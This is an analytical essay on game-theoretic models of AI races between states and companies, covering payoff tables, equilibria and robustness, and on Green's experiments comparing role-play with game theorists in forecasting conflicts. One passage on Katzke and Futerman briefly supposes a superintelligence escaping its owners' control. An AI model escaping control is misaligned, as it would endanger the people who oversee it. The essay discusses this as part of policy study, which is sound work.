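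In the other story, A and B are companies, each with a cheaper and perfectly safe model ready to launch. If both hold back, they can keep charging high prices. A company that launches alone takes its rival's customers, but at a lower profit margin.

Both stories have the same two equilibria, in which the players either both hold back or both go ahead. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, a player's expected payoff is 4*q* from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from going ahead. Holding back is better only if *q* is above two thirds. Companies that have watched each other keep prices high for years may be that confident, but two governments with a history of broken agreements may not. A forecast of what the players will do therefore depends on facts from the story that the table leaves out.

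The story also determines whether anyone else should want the players to succeed in holding back, since everybody is safer when the governments do, but customers pay too much when the companies do.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a payoff table in which racing is a prisoner's dilemma, and notes that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. The paper then argues that the table misdescribes the situation, because racing is not in a country's interest. Solving the game again would not settle this dispute, because it is about whether the payoffs match the real situation.

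The order of the payoffs is enough to find the two equilibria in the table above, but not to choose between them. If holding back alone gave a player -10 instead of 0, the order would stay the same. But the player would need to be more than 92% sure that the other side would hold back before it was better to do the same.

### Rationality, common knowledge and several equilibria

In *On the Value of Game Theory in Social Science* (1992), the economist Roger Myerson defends game theory and describes its main limits. He accepts that people in experiments often violate the axioms of rational choice that game models assume.

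Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. Participants played in pairs, each choosing safe or unsafe development in every round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and earned a larger immediate payoff. But it also raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

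The researchers expected fewer unsafe choices with the 90% ceiling than with the 60% one, but found no significant difference. The players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. But players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those behind tended to choose it more often than those ahead.

The finding about opponents needs to be replicated, because it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their planned tests found nothing. It also isn't clear evidence of irrationality, since copying an opponent can be sensible in a game with many rounds. But it suggests that a model in which each team chooses only once, as in *Racing to the precipice*, leaves out something that affects how people race.

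Game theorists also assume common knowledge, which means that every player knows the game, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Myerson defends this as a form of respect for the players, because an analyst who assumes they are at least as intelligent as the analyst must also assume they understand the game at least as well.

But AI developers openly disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose that in the race between two teams with μ and *e* at 1, one team is convinced that AI cannot cause a disaster. It takes no precautions, because it sees no benefit in them. If the worried team knows this, its best reply is to lower its safety level from 1/2 to 1/3. It then wins only two races in nine, and avoids disaster in a third of those. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 93%, without any change in the technology or in how much the teams dislike each other.

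The remaining limit Myerson identifies is that many games have more than one equilibrium. In his example, police repeatedly arrest the same two suspects. Each time, confessing takes a day off a suspect's own expected sentence and adds five days to the other's. It is an equilibrium for both suspects always to confess, but also for each to stay silent as long as the other does. Myerson expects the outcome to depend on whether the suspects see themselves as comrades or rivals, which is a question for psychologists and anthropologists.

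AI races can have the same problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that racing and restraint are both equilibria when the risk of disaster is moderate. Its players are companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If its assumptions hold, a model like this can show only that one of the equilibria will occur, which is much less useful to a government than knowing which one.

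### Modelling as a dialogue

Myerson thinks models are worth using despite these limits. He describes modelling as a dialogue in which a critic names a factor that the modeller left out, and the modeller adds it and solves the game again. When the economist Gordon Tullock objected that the players in a simple game would probably dislike risk, Myerson replied that this called for a second model with risk-averse players. He prefers a series of simple models, each adding one or two factors, to a single model that includes everything.

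A critic of *Racing to the precipice* might say that it ignores reputation, since a company known for cutting corners loses customers. Suppose each cut of size ε also costs a team *r*ε in lost business, whether or not it wins. If nobody knows any capability, the equilibrium safety level becomes

*s* = μ(1/*n* + *r*)/*e*

With two teams and both μ and *e* set to 1, an *r* of 0.25 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%, and an *r* of 0.5 reduces it to zero. The critic was right that omitting reputation mattered, and both sides can now see how strong its effect would have to be.

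Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so the team with the highest score is likely to win but not certain to. The race is still safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But if luck plays a large enough part, a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability becomes safer than one in which teams know only their own, even between bitter rivals. The critics have therefore upheld one of the surprising results and limited another to races in which luck plays a smaller part.

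Myerson defends starting from rational players by arguing that a social scientist who appeals to people's ignorance or inconsistency can explain almost anything. He also contrasts rational choice with theories in which people react to what they see and to similar past experiences. Such theories have trouble explaining why bidders in a sealed-bid auction would change their bids if the winner paid the second-highest bid instead of the highest, because bidders write a number on a sheet of paper and see nearly the same thing in both cases. This is a strong argument for using game models in AI policy, where many proposals would create rules that nobody has yet lived under.

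Myerson's dialogue between theorists and empiricists works less well when facts are scarce. A modeller who wants to show a low risk can add reputation to the model, and one who wants to show a high risk can add a rival who doesn't believe in the danger. Both models would be mathematically correct, but *r* has no empirical meaning until someone finds out how much business a careless AI company loses.

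### Can an invented world teach us about the real one?

Philosophers and economists disagree about what anyone learns from a model that is plainly unrealistic. They often argue about an example from Thomas Schelling, the economist who defended wargames. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a board of 64 squares, leaving some squares empty. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square where that is true. The coins soon separate into sharply divided areas, although no coin needs most of its neighbours to be of its own kind. Many readers feel they have learned something from this about why American cities are segregated, even though the board is very unlike a real city.

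*Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) argues that Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation describes an imaginary city, not a real one with the complications removed. Sugden thinks people can still draw conclusions about real cities from it, just as people who know that Baltimore and Philadelphia are segregated may infer that Cleveland is too. The inference is stronger if the result survives changes to the details, such as using hexagons instead of squares. It is also stronger if the imaginary world is credible in the way a realistic novel is, with people who behave as real people could.

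The weak point is the step from "this cause would produce the pattern" to "this cause did produce it". American cities also had lenders and landlords who discriminated against black residents, and this discrimination could have divided the cities even if residents had no preferences about their neighbours. Sugden admits that the step is an inductive leap and that nobody has fully justified such leaps.

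Ariel Rubinstein, a leading game theorist, does not make this leap. *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1991) describes game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they think about conflict, not an attempt to predict what they will do. Rubinstein later compared models to fables. Someone can think more clearly about flattery after reading a fable about a fox, without learning anything about foxes. On this view, game theory can be sound even if game theorists forecast badly, but a forecast is no more credible because the mathematics behind it is good. Sugden is impatient with theorists who privately admit that they are only playing a game, and asks why he should listen to them.

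Till Grüne-Yanoff took a position between these two in a 2009 article on what he calls minimal models, which don't need to resemble anything real. He argued that such a model can still teach something to people who had believed its result was impossible. Someone who thought sharp segregation could arise only from strong prejudice should be less sure after seeing Schelling's board. Sugden had already considered a similar reading and thought it too modest, because Schelling discusses real neighbourhoods and cafeterias at such length that he must be trying to explain them.

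On Rubinstein's view, *Racing to the precipice* gives people a useful question to ask: what would a team do if it learned that its rival was close behind? On Grüne-Yanoff's view, it should make people less confident that openness can only make a race safer. A single consistent example can support the claim that openness could make a race more dangerous, because that claim is only about what is possible, although a sceptic could reply that the example shows only what imaginary teams might do.

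On Sugden's view, the model could also give some reason to expect openness to make real races more dangerous, though that inference is weak so far. The result that ignorance is safest still holds when luck is added to the model, but in that result companies don't know even their own strength. That hardly describes today's companies, which test their own models constantly. The relevant comparison for them is between knowing only their own strength and knowing everyone's, and which is safer depends on μ, enmity and luck. A regulator deciding whether to make companies publish their progress would need evidence that real companies cut back on safety when they see a rival catching up.

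## When formal models of the AI race disagree

Published game models can support either answer to whether a government should race for AGI. In one recent model, two states rush to deploy AI even when they expect to end up worse off, however large the possible disaster. In another, each state pauses out of self-interest if the possible disaster is large enough. The algebra is sound in both, so the results must differ because of the assumptions.

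### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two states that are both close to AGI. Deploying it costs *I*, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deployed first wins a prize worth *V* and, in the simplest version, the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both states lose *D*, because the catastrophe is global. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

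First to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Other state: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π. With *I* = 1 and π = 0.5, this holds for any prize *V* above 2, whether *D* is 100 or a million.

A state with no rival would weigh the catastrophe against the prize and deploy only if *V* were above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which is 102 when *D* is 100. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region". At *V* = 50, for example, the first state to deploy expects 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, but it deploys because it would expect −50 if its rival went first.

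If *D* doubles to 200, the suicide region extends to 202. More of the deployments are then bad bets, but states are no keener to deploy, because the threshold for deploying is still 2.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. A state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so waiting is worth about zero. The threshold for striking is then (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With *I* = 1 and π = 0.5, the threshold rises from 102 to 202 when *D* rises from 100 to 200. The cost of war deters a strike because a state can avoid that cost by waiting.

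The contrast depends on what Tan assumes the rival will do. In the nuclear case, a state that waits gets the payoff it would have if nobody struck. In the AI case, it gets the payoff it would have if its rival deployed at once. If the AI rival might wait too, and waiting together is worth zero, the game at *V* = 50 and *D* = 100 looks like this, with the first state's payoff first:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
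|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0, 0 | −50, −26 |
| State deploys | −26, −50 | −38, −38 |

If both states try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. Each does best by copying the other, so it is an equilibrium for both to wait, and also for both to rush.

Tan replies in effect that the race is already under way, so a state should take its rival's acceleration as given. A standard argument about pre-emption supports this, but only if both states expect one of them to deploy eventually. Each then gains by deploying slightly earlier than the other, and the date keeps getting earlier until going first is no better than going second. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the race while a rival is far from being able to deploy, but warns that monitoring could set off a sprint once the rival gets close.

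The cancellation also requires both states to have exactly the same chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a state gives itself a 50% chance of deploying AI safely and its rival only 40%. It believes that going first lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 if *D* is 100. Its threshold falls to (1 − 10)/0.5 = −18, so it would deploy even a worthless AI to keep its rival from deploying first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". If the percentages were reversed, so that the state trusted its rival more than itself, its threshold would be 27.5, or 52.5 if *D* doubled. Tan considers only the first case, which is reasonable, since few developers say that their rivals are more careful than they are.

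Tan's remedies use costs and benefits that don't cancel. A penalty that only the deploying state pays raises its threshold, and a credible threat of sabotage would work similarly. With *D* = 100, a penalty of 200 for unsafe AI would raise the threshold from 2 to 202, the point at which deployment benefits the two states taken together. Guaranteeing the loser 49.5% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, but argues that a smaller penalty would still help.

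### The same danger as a reason to stop

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the usual assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this, but argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. An AI that could defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would both prefer that neither built it.

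They represent this with the following payoffs, where cooperating means not building superintelligence. (The original lists the column player's payoff first.)

| | China cooperates | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, in which each state does best to copy the other. With these payoffs, a state needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will cooperate for cooperating to be the better choice. They say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual racing would both still be equilibria, but if mutual restraint were worth 2.5 instead of 10, a state would have to be 67% sure.

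One of their own examples shows how a cautious state could end up racing. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to 5% would reverse the decision.

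Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could enforce such an agreement, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. They doubt arms control could work for AI in general, because military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are hard to tell apart. If superintelligence grows out of the general-purpose models that companies already sell, their proposal would have the same problem.

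Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find conditions in which a state should pause even if its rival keeps racing. Two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe harms each state by *C*. A racing state's AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure loosely based on expert surveys, while a pausing state's AI has none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on a number called σ (sigma). When σ is small, even a slight advantage makes a state almost certain to win.

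Suppose the states are equally capable, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 82% of the time. The table gives one state's expected payoffs, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.1226*C* |
| State races | 0.695 − 0.1226*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

Losing is worth 0 here, so *C* is the drop in value from defeat to catastrophe as a multiple of the drop from victory to defeat. If *C* is below about 1.6, the state should race whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it should copy its rival, as in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races.

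When one state is ahead, the two states can do best with different choices. If the leader would win 88% of races in which both made the same choice, and *C* is 2.5, the leader should pause and the laggard should race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

### What one side's restraint does to the risk

A single comparison covers all these cases. Let *p*₁ be the chance of catastrophe if a state goes ahead, *p*₂ the chance if it holds back, and *G* whatever else it gives up by holding back. Holding back is better if

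(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *D* > *G*

The authors disagree mainly about the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂.

| Situation | Risk if the state goes ahead | Risk if it holds back | Effect of a costlier catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan's AI race | 50% | 50% | None |
| Tan's AI race, with a less careful rival | 50% | 60% | Encourages racing |
| Tan's nuclear standoff | 50% | About 0% | Encourages restraint |
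| Katzke and Futerman's example | 10% | 20%, including Chinese domination | Encourages racing |
| Roussel and colleagues, rival pauses | 12.3% | 0% | Encourages restraint |
| Roussel and colleagues, rival races | 15% | 12.3% | Encourages restraint, but weakly |

The result in the last row depends on the questionable assumption that a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and that any superintelligence it builds is safe. That sounds more like a careful developer than a state under a moratorium. If a paused state could never win, the risk would be 15% whether or not it paused, and *C* would cancel just as *D* does in Tan's model. The state would then race against a racing rival however large *C* was. The case for pausing together would still hold, because a state that raced alone would create a danger that did not exist while both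 paused.

The same thing happens in the simple race game by Abraham and colleagues, in which both countries lose *c* if either accelerates. If the rival accelerates, a country loses *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect its choice. If the rival stays at the baseline pace, the country can avoid losing *c* by doing the same. Raising *c* can therefore make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but it cannot stop mutual acceleration from being one. Tan attributes the difference between the two models to timing, since Abraham and colleagues look at countries that have not yet started to race.

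It can also matter which side holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on how far the most advanced company is ahead of safety research, so a pause by the leader lowers the risk, while a pause by a company that is well behind has no effect at first. Racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and the companies then can't sustain a slower pace together. If the risk is high, racing stops being an equilibrium, even though the companies lose only their future profits in a catastrophe. Suppose racing would raise profits by 10% a year, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. Slowing to the pace of safety research would halve that growth, so the companies would do better to slow down together if racing carried more than about a 5% risk of catastrophe a year.

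The models therefore disagree about how much the chance of catastrophe would fall if the leading country or company stopped. Researchers can investigate this question, and the answer depends partly on how much the others copy from the leader, whether they have enough chips to continue, and whether they would be more careful with nobody ahead of them.

Restraint could reduce the risk even if it only delayed deployment. Tan assumes that the chance of safe AI rises with time spent on research, but also that a rival deploys as soon as a state decides to wait, so waiting gains no time. Suppose the chance of safe AI is 50% after two years of research and 75% after four. If one state's restraint delayed the first deployment from the second year to the fourth, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 50% to 25%. With *D* = 100, that would be worth 25 to each state.

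The models also predict different reactions to a "warning shot", an AI disaster that kills or harms many people but leaves civilisation intact. Tan expects a warning shot to change little unless governments respond with penalties or prize-sharing, and it could even lead states that trust themselves more than their rivals to speed up. Roussel and colleagues expect governments to find a moratorium more attractive the more they fear a catastrophe, and they cite open letters, polls and summits since 2023 as signs that this fear is growing.

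According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. These statements don't show whether a company truly wants everyone to slow down or hopes to race while the others slow down, because it would say the same thing in either case. What companies do after a real scare would be better evidence.

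### Whether openness and safety research help

Models also give conflicting results about policies that sound helpful. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the race and found that openness about capabilities can make it safer if luck plays a large enough part. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. The parameter *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. In their main example, with high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and less safe when it is above.

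At *m* = 1, a team whose score (capability minus precautions) is half a point higher wins 62% of the time, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. At *m* = 6, the higher-scoring team wins 95% of the time. Before requiring openness, a regulator would therefore want to know how often a slightly weaker project finishes first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues support their results with four historical cases, one for each combination of openness or secrecy and a small or large gap. In the late 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States raced to catch up, but by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. The case shows how a false belief that one is behind can fuel a race. But because the four cases serve as illustrations of these combinations, they are little evidence of how often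 history fits the model.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show how safety research can make disaster more likely. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version it understands better. In one example with fairly low enmity, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the risk from the most powerful version is above about 20%, the states can settle on waiting or using the weaker one. If safety research lowers that risk to 16%, both states use the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises.

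Economists call this risk compensation, where people sometimes respond to a safer product by taking more chances with it. In this model, safety research reduces the danger again once states are already using their most powerful version at every stage, because they have nothing more dangerous left to deploy. States are more likely to be in that position when enmity is high. To know whether a particular safety advance will help, a researcher therefore needs to know what governments or companies would have deployed without it.

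Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found when everyone's capability is public. In *Racing to the precipice*, greater capability helps a team win but doesn't itself make its AI safer. In Stafford and colleagues' later model, knowledge also makes the technology safer, so a laggard that catches up can get the same performance at less risk. When enmity is high and a laggard's weaker technology might still win, the laggard may gamble instead of waiting to learn more.

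This has some support from the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. But an unsafe choice in that game put only the player who made it at risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hit both sides.

*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can last without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for winning are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

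### Robustness and the freedom to choose assumptions

Robustness checks test whether a result still holds when the model changes. Modellers can change the numbers, the shape of a formula, or something more basic, such as who the players are. Stafford and colleagues change three basic features. They let a disaster harm only the state that caused it, remove the stage at which the technology becomes perfectly safe, and add a third state. Their main results hold each time, which makes it less likely that the results depend on any of these features.

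A check is useful only if the result could have failed it. Tan points out that the findings hold however the value of AGI changes over time, but neither threshold depends on those changes, so the findings could not have failed this check. Adding more players doesn't test the cancellation either, as long as each player suffers the same catastrophe whoever deploys. Letting the rival wait, fall behind schedule or take more care does test it, and the cancellation doesn't hold in any of these cases.

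The same caution applies when several models agree. Roussel and colleagues note that their model, like those of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, makes restraint easier when losing the race is less costly. But Emery-Xu and colleagues extended Armstrong's model, and Roussel and colleagues use much the same payoffs. In the basic version of all three, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so their agreement is little more evidence than one model's result. Stafford and colleagues also find that enmity never makes a race safer, which is stronger evidence because the states in their model can wait and learn over many periods. But all four models assume a single prize for winning, so they could all be wrong if AI brings no such prize.

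The choice of numbers gives a modeller another way to steer the result, besides adding or leaving out a factor. The table shows how the two thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model change for equally capable states when one number changes at a time:

| Assumption | *C* above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | *C* above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk from racing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
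| σ = 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 5% risk from racing | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Nobody has measured σ for superintelligence, and a modeller could defend 0.05 or 0.2 as easily as 0.1. At 0.2, a state should pause alone even if a catastrophe is only moderately worse than defeat. At 0.05, the catastrophe has to be more than fifty times worse than defeat. The last row is also surprising, because a lower risk makes a state readier to pause alone. In this model, a racing state that takes smaller risks also gains less speed, so it gives up less by pausing.

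Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. The team doesn't appear to have chosen its numbers to suit that cause. It shows results for three combinations of *W* and σ, publishes formulas that let anyone try others, and admits that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

A modeller can reduce this freedom by committing to a range for each number before solving the model, or by letting somebody who expects the opposite result choose the range. Reporting where the conclusion stops holding also helps, as Emery-Xu and colleagues do for openness. Tan and Roussel's team could each estimate how much an American pause would lower the chance of catastrophe if China did not pause. If their estimates were close, they would know they disagree more about how to build a model than about the world.

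## Direct tests of role-play against game theory

Nobody can yet check a model of an AI race against the race's outcome, but researchers can describe conflicts that have already ended to role-players and game theorists and compare how often each group predicts what happened. Green (2002) did this with six conflicts and reports in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* that role-players were right 64% of the time and game theorists 37%. People using only their own judgement were right 28% of the time, and picking answers at random would have scored 27%.

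### Six conflicts with known endings

All six conflicts were real and involved a few parties with a lot at stake. Dutch artists wanted financial support from their government. An appliance maker wanted to sell through supermarkets. American football players demanded 55% of their league's revenue. Managers at British Steel argued over whether to buy new plants, and the directors of a drug company had to decide how to handle a harmful drug. Nurses in New Zealand went on strike over pay.

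For each conflict, forecasters read the same description and chose from the same list of three to six possible decisions. For British Steel, the choices were to buy no new plants, one or two, so a random choice would be right a third of the time. The 27% is the average of these chance rates across all six conflicts.

Most of the people using unaided judgement were students, as were most of the role-players. Those using unaided judgement read the description and ticked the decision they thought most likely. Each role-player read about a single role, such as the finance director, and only then about the conflict. In the two conflicts that Green ran himself, British Steel and the nurses, role-players put on badges with their characters' names and formed groups with one person in each role. They could hold formal meetings or talk in private, usually for up to an hour, and then marked the option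 that matched their group's decision. Each group's decision counted as one forecast, so 933 role-players produced only 158 forecasts.

Green assigned most of the British Steel roles at random. In one session, he asked "natural leaders" to play the chairman and people who were good with numbers to play the finance director or chief planner. Five of the eight groups in that session were right, compared with five of the other nine, so matching people to roles made no obvious difference. In the nurses' dispute, he asked most players whether they would tend to side with a union or with management, and cast them accordingly.

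Green looked for game theorists by emailing 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 sent forecasts. These 21 worked alone, spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and had a median of six years' experience in the field.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
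| Football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| British Steel | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average of all six | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |
| Average without the drug company | 28% | 27% | 28% | 61% |

The drug company case supplied 16 of the game theorists' 37 correct forecasts. Without it, their average falls to 28%, the same as chance. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues for leaving that case out. (This is J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, not the Armstrong who worked on *Racing to the precipice*.) The role-players were all directors of the same company, and nobody played the consumers or the regulator. The exercise therefore did not simulate opposing parties responding to each other, the situation for which Armstrong had already recommended role-play.

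That is a fair reason to leave the conflict out, but it was the only one in which the game theorists did better. Green offers a possible explanation, based on the work of the economist Herbert Gintis. People tend to act out of self-interest when they deal with strangers through a market, but often behave differently when they deal with each other directly. The directors would never meet the patients, and they acted out of self-interest. One case is weak evidence, but a company deciding whether to release a risky AI model to millions of unknown users may be more like the drug company than the nurses.

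### Three conflicts chosen to suit game theory

The International Journal of Forecasting published Green's article with several commentaries. Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. Green looked for the types that game theorists had tried to predict in published work, such as disputes over a shared resource or a company's entry into a new market. He added three conflicts of those types and dropped the one involving the drug company, which left eight conflicts.

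Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gives these results:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| A telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Iraq and Syria, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Average of all eight | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

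(Green's 2004 working paper, which used slightly different data, gives 32% for unaided judgement.) Game theorists did better on the new conflicts, averaging 39% against 26% on the five old ones. This gives Erev, Roth and Goodwin some support, although nearly all of the improvement comes from one conflict. Role-players did about equally well on both sets, at 63% and 61%.

The results went against what most people expect. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people interested in conflicts how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role-players.

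The conflict between Iraq and Syria is the closest of the eight to a crisis between states over AI. Syria had dammed the Euphrates, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, both armies were massing on the border, and Saudi Arabia brought the two governments together to talk. This conflict also had the smallest gap between role-players and game theorists. Nine of ten role-play groups and six of eight game theorists correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Students using their own judgement were right about half the time. The large average advantage of role-play therefore comes mainly from disputes about pay, business and public money.

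### Did the experts solve a model?

Green tested how game theorists forecast in practice, without requiring them to build and solve a game model. He asked them how they had reached each forecast, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10 for how far the expert had applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts rated 3 or higher were right 42% of the time and the rest 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students also agreed poorly on the ratings.

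Green concedes in the 2005 article that he has no evidence that any of the experts built a formal model, and he finds it unclear why they wouldn't have if it would have helped. An obvious reason is that they were unpaid volunteers and a model of a takeover battle might take weeks. Of the 90 experts who explained why they declined to take part, 72 said they were too busy. Green found that experts who spent longer on a conflict were no more accurate, but most spent less than an hour, so this is weak evidence of what a few weeks of modelling would achieve.

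Armstrong's better defence is that a manager who consults a game theorist depends on the theorist's ability to match the situation to the right game, as well as on the theory. If experts cannot do that from a written description, the theory is of little use to the manager, however good it is. More experienced theorists were also no more accurate than less experienced ones.

One theorist who declined to take part complained that the descriptions gave too little information about preferences and institutions to identify a model. The role-players managed with the same descriptions, perhaps because they could fill the gaps from their own experience of arguments and negotiations. A modeller has to fill them with numbers, and *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* warns that game theory's predictions are "notoriously sensitive" to details that researchers can seldom observe outside a laboratory.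 Models of AI races have the same problem.

Green's experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on a game theorist's quick opinion, but weak evidence against published AI race models, which do specify payoffs and solve for the result.

### Were there enough conflicts?

More than 1,100 people took part in the first study, but they considered only six conflicts. Having more groups play the same conflicts would reveal little about conflicts in general, and the same limitation applies to running one language model a thousand times.

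If the two methods were equally good, role-players would have an even chance of scoring higher on each conflict. In the combined results they scored higher on all eight, which would happen by luck about 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). If the drug company conflict is included, they scored higher on eight of nine, and the chance of at least eight is about 2%. This is fairly strong evidence that role-play does better on conflicts like these. But five of the eight wins came from the first study, and the second added only three, which would happen by luck one time in eight.

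The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. It averages 31 percentage points over the eight conflicts, and the variation between them gives a 95% range of roughly 21 to 41 points. That range assumes the eight are a random sample of a wider group, but Green acknowledges that he chose conflicts he could easily get information about, and that these may happen to suit game theory badly.

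The lists of answers are another weakness. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was compiled after the conflict was over, which guaranteed that it included something close to the real outcome. Even so, for three of the conflicts, most of the five people who compared the options with the actual outcome thought none matched it completely. Green asked them to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. On this measure role-play averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so his ranking does not depend on treating near misses as failures.

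Both methods used the same lists of options, but role-players could see the options while they negotiated, and Green told them their decision would have to match one. The list may have steered them towards a realistic settlement they would not have thought of themselves. Researchers could test this by giving some groups the list only after they had finished negotiating.

Armstrong was also not a neutral judge of the work. He and his colleagues had supplied four of the six original conflicts and 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts. His earlier review, *Role playing* (2001), had reported that role-play was right in 56% of predictions and unaided opinion in 16%. Armstrong discloses that he told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the article if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. He argues that the design favoured the game theorists, who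 had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the students took part only because they were in class that day. He may be right, but his involvement makes a repeat by somebody with no stake in role-play more valuable.

### Is this what game theory is for?

Some of the experts who turned Green down rejected the task itself. One wrote that his work aimed to help a player act in their own interests, and that what people do depends on their psychology. Another called game theory "a mediocre predictor of actual behaviour". Wright, another of the journal's commentators, thought game theory could forecast general market behaviour and abstract laboratory games but was limited in one-off conflicts, according to a blog summary of his comment, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016).

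Green's reply, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), defends forecasting accuracy as a fair test of game theory. He has a good case, because some game theorists recommend their methods for forecasting. He also suggests that other uses of game theory may be ill founded if it cannot forecast. This is largely right when game theory is used to advise a player. If a government offers inspections on the basis of a game model, it is relying on the model's prediction of how its rival will respond, and a poor prediction would make the advice poor too.

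Green's test applies when somebody takes a model's equilibrium as a prediction of what Washington or Beijing will do, but the suggestion goes too far for other uses of models. *Racing to the precipice* can show that openness might make a race more dangerous without predicting what any company will do. Myerson uses models to find out what one added factor changes, and that doesn't require a correct forecast of a particular dispute either.

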